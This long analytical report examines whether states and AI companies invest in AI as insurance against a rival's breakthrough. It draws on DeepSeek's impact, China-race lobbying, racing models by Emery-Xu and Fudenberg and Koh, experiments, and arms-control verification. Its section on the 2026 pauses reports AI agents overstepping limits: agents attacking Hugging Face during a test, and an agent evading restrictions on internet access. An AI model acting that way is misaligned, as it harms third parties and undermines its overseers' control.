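Meta has no comparable cloud business, so profit explains its spending less fully. AI does improve its advertising, but Zuckerberg has also given a reason closer to insurance, which is that the investment would reduce the loss from a rival's success. In a 2024 letter on why Meta published its models, he recalled how Apple had restricted what Meta could build for iPhones and said he wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed technology again.

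Meta's choice of research looks less like a broad hedge. For years it funded a laboratory led by Yann LeCun, who considers language models a dead end and works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in that laboratory, and LeCun left soon afterwards to start his own company. Meta was spending more on AI than ever, but on a narrower set of ideas. If LeCun is right, investors in his company will have the hedge that Meta gave up. Alphabet has kept a wider range of research, working on quantum computers, robotics and simulated worlds as well as language models.

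Fear of a rival influenced the founding of some AI developers more than it influences their present budgets. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders have likewise argued that it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Both companies began as pre-emptive investments against a less trusted rival. But their founders wanted to lead, and a company whose plan depends on being first is racing even if its reasons are defensive.

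### Whether DeepSeek changed spending plans

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, alarmed investors sold shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in market value. If companies were investing out of fear of a rival's breakthrough, the surprise of R1 should have affected their plans.

Theory does not clearly predict whether R1 would increase or reduce investment in a hedge. R1 was evidence that Chinese developers were more capable than many executives had thought, which would raise *p*. It was also evidence that a follower could match an advanced model quickly and cheaply, which would make a hedge less valuable. In the running example, if the chance of a breakthrough doubled to 4% and the time an unprepared follower needed to catch up halved to 20 months, a hedge that removed 30% of the gap would still be worth $60 billion.

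Meta had announced its plan for 2025 three days before the fall in Nvidia's shares and confirmed it two days after. Microsoft also kept to an $80 billion plan from early January. Alphabet and Amazon published figures in the first week of February, both well above their spending in 2024, but they had told investors the previous October to expect an increase. All three companies in this table later exceeded their plans:

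| Company | Plan for 2025 in late January or early February (billion dollars) | Actual spending in 2025 (billion dollars) | Increase over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60–65 | 72 | 16% |
| Alphabet | 75 | 91 | 22% |
| Amazon | about 100 | 131 | 31% |

The timing makes R1 an unlikely cause of these increases. Meta first raised its plan at the end of April, and Alphabet in July. Meta cited new data centres and more expensive equipment, while Alphabet cited demand for its cloud services. A company with good reason to hide its fear might have given the same explanations, but that fear would still have had little visible effect for three to six months after R1's release.

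The surprise seems to have affected methods and staffing more. American developers studied how DeepSeek had trained R1 so cheaply, and several soon released reasoning models at lower prices. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI research in June, offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million and bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for about $14 billion. However, Meta's Llama 4 model had disappointed users in April, so he also had a reason to act that was unrelated to DeepSeek.

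The immediate effect of R1 in Washington was new calls to loosen the rules on AI, according to Transformer. Fewer rules might help American companies move faster, but they don't add researchers, chips or alternative methods.

R1 was a domestic success in China, and companies there spent more after its release. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in computing over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. Chinese companies raised spending in response to a domestic success at least as visibly as American companies did in response to a rival's, which fits a profit motive better than a precautionary one.

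### Who benefits from fear of China

Some of the people who warn most about China would profit from the response to their warnings. Transformer traces the American story of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulating his company. When senators questioned him about Meta's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

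Defence contractors cited the same threat when asking for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The software company Palantir also pressed for a larger military AI budget, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Whatever figures Wang had in mind, his comparison is misleading if company spending counts, because Bank of America's estimate of AI spending across all of China in 2025 is less than a quarter of what four American companies spent.

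A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended in 2021 that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that buys shares in data-centre and power businesses. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

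All this makes public warnings less informative, but it does not show that the fear is insincere or wrong. Aschenbrenner may have bought the shares because he believed his own argument. Transformer accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which financed two of the research organisations that the article says shaped Biden's policy. The investigation is strongest on who promoted the race and how they gained, but it cannot establish how much officials would have spent without lobbying.

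Some critics think the rivalry is largely imaginary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between America and China began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. If so, a company that warns Congress about China may be hedging against another American company. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Lobbying, rather than a weapon, would then have started the spiral that Jervis described.

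Government agencies have their own interests. The Department of Energy built the Genesis Mission largely from laboratories, supercomputers and data it already had, much as Soviet designers relabelled old projects as answers to SDI. An agency may rename existing work because it fears a rival or because it wants a larger budget, and an outsider who sees only the announcement cannot tell which.

### The pauses of 2026

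OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work, which they would be very reluctant to do if fear of a rival determined their decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The pauses followed a test in July in which its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

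In September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

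These decisions show that both companies will give up some speed when they see a danger in their own systems, even while competitors continue. They are evidence against the simplest explanation, that fear of a rival overrides everything else. But two weeks is only about a ninth of the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured between the best closed and open-weight models, so a company with a lead that size could pause briefly and still expect to keep it. Leading American developers are often closer to one another than that, which makes the pauses riskier and therefore stronger evidence against that explanation.

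OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some uses of what they had built but kept the people, chips and software, and therefore most of their latent capability. None of the announcements included cancelling a data centre or dismissing a research team. A hedger could pause in the same way, because it needs to be able to respond quickly but does not need to train its most dangerous model continuously. A company that invests in order to win would find pausing harder. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra may give its rivals more reason to hedge, because they cannot test the model.

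### How players behave in simulated races

Simulation games let researchers watch people make these decisions before a real breakthrough happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play American and Chinese governments and companies. The teams divide resources among lines of research, adopt policies and can act in secret, and the organisers decide what happens next. Governments in these games tended to be dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI while companies built the next. They could catch up only by regulating the pace of AI development or investing in anticipation, and cooperation was hard to achieve.

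The second of those options is a form of hedging, so the games are weak evidence that hidden progress encourages early investment. The organisers did not run the same game with progress visible to some groups and hidden from others, so nobody knows how much of the behaviour came from secrecy. Players also know they are in a game about an AI race, which may lead them to race.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The basic rule predicts this, because a large first-mover advantage raises *L*. The exercise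 also shows that people given the same scenario can disagree about the size of that advantage and therefore give different advice.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about a different response to fear of a rival's breakthrough. RAND designed it to study when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect willingness to take risks. Players who think a breakthrough is near may prefer sabotage to a hedge that would take years to prepare. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, and a few sessions of a new game cannot show how often real governments would choose either response.

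A laboratory experiment provides a contrast because both players see the same information, including each other's progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants play companies in a technological race. Each round, they choose safe or unsafe development, and whoever has taken the most steps at the end wins. The number of rounds varies, with a minimum of five and an average of ten, so players can't plan for a known last round. As the title indicates, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, much as the weaker state does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

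Those players knew they were behind. If people respond the same way when they only imagine that a rival is ahead, hidden progress could lead both sides of an even race to develop AI unsafely. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the scores hidden from half of the pairs and comparing their choices with those of the rest. They could also let players buy insurance against coming second, which would distinguish people who want to win from people who are afraid to lose.

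### How strong the evidence is for each actor

An investment can work as a hedge even if it was made for another reason. For example, the data centres that Amazon builds to serve its customers would also help the United States respond to a Chinese breakthrough. The ratings below therefore concern only whether an actor invests because it fears a rival's breakthrough.

| Actor | Best evidence of hedging | Most likely alternative | Strength of the evidence |
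|---|---|---|---|
| United States government | Emergency access to computing power; proposed research on new kinds of AI | Wanting to win; pressure from contractors | Moderate for a few small measures, weak for most spending |
| Chinese government | Long-term funding for brain-inspired and embodied AI | Belief in those methods; chip shortages; economic growth | Moderate for deliberate breadth, weak for fear of an American breakthrough |
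| South Korean government | Five parallel teams | Fear of dependence on foreign models | Strong for insurance, weak for insurance against a breakthrough |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's fear of dependence and acceptance of waste | Wanting to win; better advertising | Moderate, but for a narrow hedge |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | Alphabet's range of research and Pichai's remarks | Demand from customers | Weak |
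| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their founders' fear of less trusted developers | Wanting to lead; revenue | Strong for fear of rivals, weak for hedging |

The two governments are harder to judge than the companies because their most relevant programmes may be secret. A government that feared a hidden breakthrough would have good reason to hide its response, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that secrecy and technology controls around AI have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. A large precautionary programme would also be difficult to hide for long, because it would take researchers and chips off a market where companies are competing fiercely for them.

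## When the investment itself risks a shared disaster

The basic rule for a hedge counts only the damage from a rival's breakthrough. But a programme started as a precaution could also contribute to a disaster, through an accident, misuse or loss of control, that harms the buyer along with everyone else. In the first worked example, a $50 billion hedge gave protection worth $60 billion, a net gain of $10 billion. Suppose the hedge also raises the chance of a shared disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and that this disaster would cost the buyer $10,000 billion, as much as a rival's breakthrough would. The extra expected loss is 0.001 × $10,000 billion, or $10 billion, which cancels the net gain.

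If *b* is the amount by which the hedge raises the chance of a shared disaster, and *D* is what the disaster would cost the buyer, the rule becomes

*p* × *r* × *L* − *b* × *D* > *C*

A smaller increase in the risk of a shared disaster would cancel the hedge's gain than in the case of provoking the rival, where the rival's chance of a breakthrough had to rise by about 0.14 percentage points. The threshold is lower because the hedge saves nothing in a disaster that strikes both sides, whereas it would still save 30% of the loss from a breakthrough it had provoked.

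Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a planner will rarely know whether a hedge passes this test. A planner can more easily judge whether a purchase is likely to raise or lower the risk. If the $50 billion included safety research that cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 points, the net gain would double to $20 billion. A reserve of idle chips does little harm by itself. The danger comes from what the two sides build and how carefully they build it, and an investment can affect both by changing the rivalry.

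### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this problem. Teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of being first by taking fewer precautions. The team with the best combination of skill and haste always wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. In this model, when teams strongly dislike losing to each other, the race can be more dangerous if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

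Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model. Two states compete, and four quantities determine what happens:

- Capability is a number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. A state cannot change it during the race.
- Safety is a number between 0 and 1 that each state chooses. It is the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety.
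- Enmity measures how much a state minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity.
- Decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance matters. A state's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−decisiveness × lead)).

In the limiting case, decisiveness is infinite and the better performer always wins. Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and both states know that one has a capability 0.3 higher than the other's. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. The laggard chooses a tenth of that, about 0.033. This makes their performances equal, and in the limit the leader wins, with a 67% chance of disaster.

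Neither state would gain by changing its choice. If the leader took any more care, the laggard would win. The laggard could win by taking slightly less care, but its technology would then work safely less than 3.3% of the time, giving it an expected payoff below the 0.033 (0.1 × ⅓) it already gets by letting the leader win.

A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. With enmity still at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89% with a lead of 0.1 and 33% with a lead of 0.6, while a lead of 0.9 or more lets the leader be completely safe. With a lead of 0.3, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 40%.

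Whether a hedge raises or lowers the risk of disaster therefore depends on who makes it. A follower's hedge that narrowed a visible lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 67% to 89%, while a leader's hedge that widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would halve that chance. But the model treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out the follower's likely response, which in Koubi's account of arms races is to spend more.

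### Why more information can be worse

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the unknown case, a state doesn't know even its own capability. In the private case, each state knows its own but not its rival's, and in the public case both know both. With infinite decisiveness and enmity of 0.9, their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the states might have:

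| Maximum capability | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

States are safest when they don't know their own strength. When they know it, strong states give up part of their advantage for safety and weak ones cut corners on it, which brings their performances closer together. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44, performances span a range of 0.68, compared with 1.44 when no state knows its own capability. A small cut in safety then lets a state overtake about twice as many possible rivals, so every state has more reason to make one. Even the most capable state chooses a safety level of 0.76, below the 0.80 that every state chooses in the unknown case. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the unknown case is never more dangerous than the private one, at any level of decisiveness. Real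 states usually know something about their own capability, so the unknown case is more a benchmark than a policy option.

Comparing the private and public cases is harder because publicity has two opposite effects. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, and rivals that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the table, the second effect is larger when the maximum capability is above about 1.44. (The paper prints a condition that would put this boundary at about 2.8, but its other formulas imply 1.44.)

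Lower decisiveness weakens the second effect. Close rivals cut safety because a tiny advantage could settle the race, and they stop doing so once luck matters more. The table shows this for two equally capable states that know they are equal, with enmity at 0.9:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% |
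| 10 | 73% | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

When information is private, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners because they know they are weak. These states change their behaviour more slowly as decisiveness falls, so public information becomes safer than private information. In a simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44, this happens at a decisiveness of about 6. The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), still finds that public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high.

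Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra spending would speed up the work, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States spent heavily and accepted more risk. Greater certainty about the physics was not the only reason, since the country had also entered the war by then.

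If decisiveness in AI also rises as developers learn which methods work, openness about capabilities would be safest early and could become dangerous near the end. But decisiveness is very hard to measure. Grok 4's much larger training run did not put it ahead of GPT-5, which suggests that a lead in resources, at least, does not guarantee a better model.

The results so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, the loser's precautions matter too. Each state then benefits less from its own care, so it takes less. With a maximum capability of 1.44, enmity of 0.9 and infinite decisiveness, the chance of disaster in the unknown case rises from 20% to 56% if the winner's and loser's safety count equally. AI seems closer to this second version, since a follower's experiments can go wrong as easily as a leader's.

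### How far a race goes before both sides stop

In these models, each state chooses its level of safety once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a working paper from July, examines how long two competitors keep going when they can react to each other. Two identical firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As long as either is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

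A firm whose rival has stopped weighs the growth in its own profit against the risk of disaster. If further development raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, it continues until the risk also reaches a rate of 50% a year. A firm that counts only lost profit will accept a great deal of danger, and a public with more at stake would want it to stop much sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh derive lower and upper limits on how far two firms take a technology if each sees immediately when the other stops. The firms take it at least as far as one would if the other had never started. They take it no further than a firm would if it always believed that an equally advanced rival was about to stop for good. Beyond that upper limit, a firm left alone would stop at once, so each firm can stop at the limit knowing that the other will see this and do the same.

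In one of their examples, the risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year, taking one unit of time as a year. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop after one year, and the chance of disaster by then is 22%. If better technology wins a moderately larger share of the market, the technology advances for 1.9 to 3.5 years, and the cumulative chance of disaster rises to between 44% and 78%.

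The lower of these limits applies to a leader with no serious rival, and the upper one to a leader with a rival close behind. In this model, the risk depends only on the most advanced technology, so a follower's hedge doesn't add to it directly. But the hedge can still raise the risk by giving the leader a reason to go further.

### When a rival's restraint takes time to see

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone falls behind during the delay, while its rival's work continues to risk disaster. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, which makes disaster certain.

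The main example has a constant disaster risk of 100% a year, so an endless race would last a year on average before disaster struck. A firm's own development raises its profit at 50% a year, its rival's development lowers it at 25%, and future profit is discounted at 10% a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay is more than 15 years. If the risk is 60% a year instead, the threshold falls to 7 years. With shorter delays, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather the other stopped first, so they may overshoot the limit that applies under perfect visibility. The overshoot becomes small as detection becomes fast.

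The firms can tolerate such long delays because each is certain that the other is rational and will stop when it sees its rival stop. The result changes a great deal if each thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Call the chance that a rival is rational the level of trust. In the same example, with a risk of 100% a year, the formulas give these boundaries:

| Average delay | Low trust: always race | Medium trust: may race or stop | High trust: usually stop |
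|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 6.9% | 6.9–30% | above 30% |
| 2 years | below 8.7% | 8.7–17% | above 17% |
| 1 year | below 11% | none | above 11% |
| 6 months | below 7.9% | none | above 7.9% |
| 1 month | below 5.2% | none | above 5.2% |

At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At medium trust, two rational firms may stop together at the start or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high trust, the chance that they race forever is capped. With 50% trust and a one-year delay, for example, it is at most 1.5%.

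Faster monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop together before it makes it easier. If trust is 8%, two rational firms can stop together when the average monitoring delay is four years, but not when it is one or two years. At six months, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

This happens because firms can stop in two ways, and faster news affects them differently. They can stop together at an agreed time, but each is then tempted to carry on until it sees the other stop. Fast news strengthens this temptation because the wait for confirmation is short and has little downside. Or one firm can stop first and hope the other follows. Fast news helps here because a rational rival will follow sooner. Moderately fast monitoring can therefore rule out a joint stop without being fast enough to make any firm willing to stop first.

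The trust levels in the table are low because the assumed danger is extreme. If the risk is 60% a year and the average delay is one year, the boundary between low and high trust rises from 11% to 25%. A government that put the risk far below 60% a year would have little reason to stop first, however much it trusted its rival.

### Advancing no faster than safety allows

Stopping permanently is an extreme form of restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called instead for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

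Each of two identical firms now chooses a speed between zero and full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no risk while the most advanced technology stays within the limit that safety allows. Beyond that limit, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if the firms pause. When the firms are level, they can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

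Suppose safety advances at half the firms' full speed, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 50 percentage points to its annual profit growth, and its rival's subtracts 25. Each firm's profit then grows 25% a year if both race and 12.5% if both slow to the pace of safety. For simplicity, assume the risk of disaster is the same at any distance beyond the safe level.

- If the risk is below 12.5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Both firms earn more by racing, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk costs.
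- Between 12.5% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace themselves, but neither wants to do so against a rival that always races. This is a trust dilemma.
- Above 25%, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm that slows down against a racing rival gives up growth of 25% a year but, for as long as it holds the lead, avoids a larger risk.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and of safety. If firms can also respond to past actions, threatening to race forever after any breach can sustain pacing in the middle range as well, but not below 12.5%.

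Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, they would fall to 5% and 10%, because a firm that paced itself would give up less growth. Funding safety research could therefore make restraint easier as well as reduce the risk directly, although the model has a fixed speed of safety research and does not include its funding. Even very rapid progress would not remove the problem, because the firms would still race if the risk were low enough.

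Deployment lag makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's rival sees its progress only when the firm deploys it, and profit and danger also begin then. A firm that breaks the arrangement can develop at full speed throughout the lag and keep the lead it has built, even if its rival then races in response. With the figures above, and future profit losing value at 30% a year, the longest lag that allows pacing depends heavily on the risk:

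| Risk of disaster beyond the safe level (a year) | Longest deployment lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | none |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | any lag |

OpenAI's lags of four to seven months with o3 and GPT-4 would prevent pacing if the risk were 13% a year, but not if it were 15%. Developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators see their internal models. But the extension probably understates the problem because it assumes that a model does no harm before its developer deploys it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

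### What people did in an experimental race

Formal models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested real people in a simpler race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Safe development moved a player forward one step a round, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe play also earned more in each round, whatever the opponent did. The winner received a 100-point prize, which players shared if they tied.

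A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this loss rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 10% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect to earn slightly more than two who always chose safe development, but with a 60% or 90% maximum they could expect to earn much less.

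The results supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations and easily explained by chance. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, played unsafely more often than the other two, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. One caption gives the opposite direction, which conflicts with the regression results.

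Players responded much more clearly to each other. The odds of unsafe play were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high when the opponent had played unsafely in the previous round. This fits the worry that one visible breach leads to another, though the researchers warn that the association doesn't prove cause.

The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title describes, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which both had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed,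 so the effect of falling behind needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about shared disasters, because a player's risk-taking could not cause a setback for anyone else. The participants, 44% of them from South Africa, were anonymous individuals playing a short game for small sums, whereas a government has advisers, a longer time horizon and far more to lose. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a setback that wipes out both players' earnings.

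### From two firms to the United States and China

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes to both papers that their results might apply to the United States and China, but their formal results cover two identical firms. The two countries differ in capability, in how they judge the danger and in how much control they have over their companies.

The effect of delay should hold fairly well between unequal countries, since a country that holds back will still lose ground while it waits for its rival to notice and respond. The exact boundaries will change, because a leader and a follower lose different amounts by waiting. The finding that close rivals are more dangerous than distant ones in a decisive race also holds, because Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for unequal states from the start.

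The upper limit on how far a race goes is much less likely to hold. It requires each side to stop permanently and to see immediately when the other has stopped, but a government that pauses a programme can restart it. Fudenberg and Koh accept that the limit would no longer apply if firms could resume. Threats to resume could then prolong a race or support an earlier stop.

Pacing would be politically difficult in ways the model leaves out. When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed while the leader slows down to let it catch up. Two similar companies might accept this, but an American government that describes its goal as global dominance in AI would find it hard to let China close a gap of seven or eight months. In this equilibrium, a leader that is too far beyond the safe level also keeps racing forever, so pacing may never begin if the countries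 wait too long.

Each country also has several developers. The leading American companies are often closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so a government that agreed to slow down would have to restrain all of them. The two-player models cannot show how hard that would be.

Disagreement about the size of the danger could matter as much as differences in capability. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, as before, and one government puts the risk of disaster at 30% a year while the other puts it at 10%. By the boundaries above, the first would have reason to slow down even if the other didn't, and the second would race whatever the first did. This example is only illustrative, because the model assumes both sides agree about the risk. But it suggests that shared evidence about the danger might encourage restraint more than a promise from either side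 would.

All the numerical boundaries depend on assumptions about disaster that are mostly guesses. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would hold back at a lower level of risk, while one that considered defeat as bad as disaster would hold back less.

A higher risk of disaster can make firms continue development for longer if stopping doesn't remove the risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping does remove it, so a higher risk always makes firms stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh also consider technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A firm's decision to stop then depends on how much further development adds to the existing risk. Suppose future profit loses value at 10% a year and another year of development adds 2 percentage points to the annual risk. If the risk is already 10% a year, a firm stops once development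 raises its profit by less than 10% a year. If the risk is already 40%, it stops only when the gain falls below 4%, because it has less expected future profit to lose.

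## Monitoring, agreements and threats as substitutes for investment

A government would have less need to invest broadly as a hedge if something else protected it from a rival's secret breakthrough. It could agree with the rival that both will hold back, and monitor whether the rival does. It could also threaten to sabotage the rival's project, offer technology in return for restraint, or try to prove that it is holding back itself. Each of these works less well when neither side can see much of what the other is doing.

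### Why inspection may reveal too much

Two rivals that both armed less could keep the same balance of power and save money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries seldom do this. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but this leaves open why countries refuse to remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

Their explanation is that inspectors looking for cheating also learn about the host's weaknesses. In their model, an agreement works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but don't learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the host's weaknesses than keep the agreement. Suppose a country would cheat unless inspectors had a 60% chance of catching it, but any inspection with more than a 40% chance would leave it open to attack. No inspection could then meet both requirements,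 even though both sides would gain from an agreement.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself. They reject the common view that he did so to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, which is close to the account that Baliga and Sjöström cite.

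Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree on aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have told which a factory was making, and Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

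The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Other disputes also stood in the way of agreement, so we can't attribute all of that arming to the fear of inspectors. But the fear appears in the records of very different governments, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse.

Inspectors who want to know whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions have to examine its software, which is what the owner needs to keep secret. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the capability itself, whereas one who learned a missile's design would still have to build the missile. Inspectors might also learn how the site protects its networks.

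Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites in open societies, where there are fewer secrets to expose. Private companies own most American data centres, which should reduce the risk, but some of those companies also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. China's government would probably see more risk in foreign inspectors, as the Soviet government did for most of the Cold War.

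### Inspections designed to reveal little

American and Soviet negotiators worked around a similar problem in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of missiles that were carried on trucks, so satellites could not count them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the inspections good enough.

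Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable system for AI in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a short code computed from the weights of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, compare the codes with the record, and repeat short stretches of training in a facility that both sides trusted. They could then confirm, without taking the model away, that the run had kept to the agreed limits.

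Methods for verifying AI agreements are not ready for use between hostile governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches, ranging from security features built into chips to programmes for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. Inspectors could start sooner by counting declared chips and metering electricity, which needs no new hardware. That would tell them how much computing a declared site could do, but not what it was computing, and they would still have to find undeclared sites.

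Neutral inspectors could report only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that each side would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and to keep the other side's spies out, and that the inspections in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

Even good inspectors are useful only if they discover a breach while a government can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this window for discovery changes while two countries pause their AI development. The window is the time a secret programme would need to catch up with the leading country, minus the time the leader would need to restart its own. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the catch-up time.

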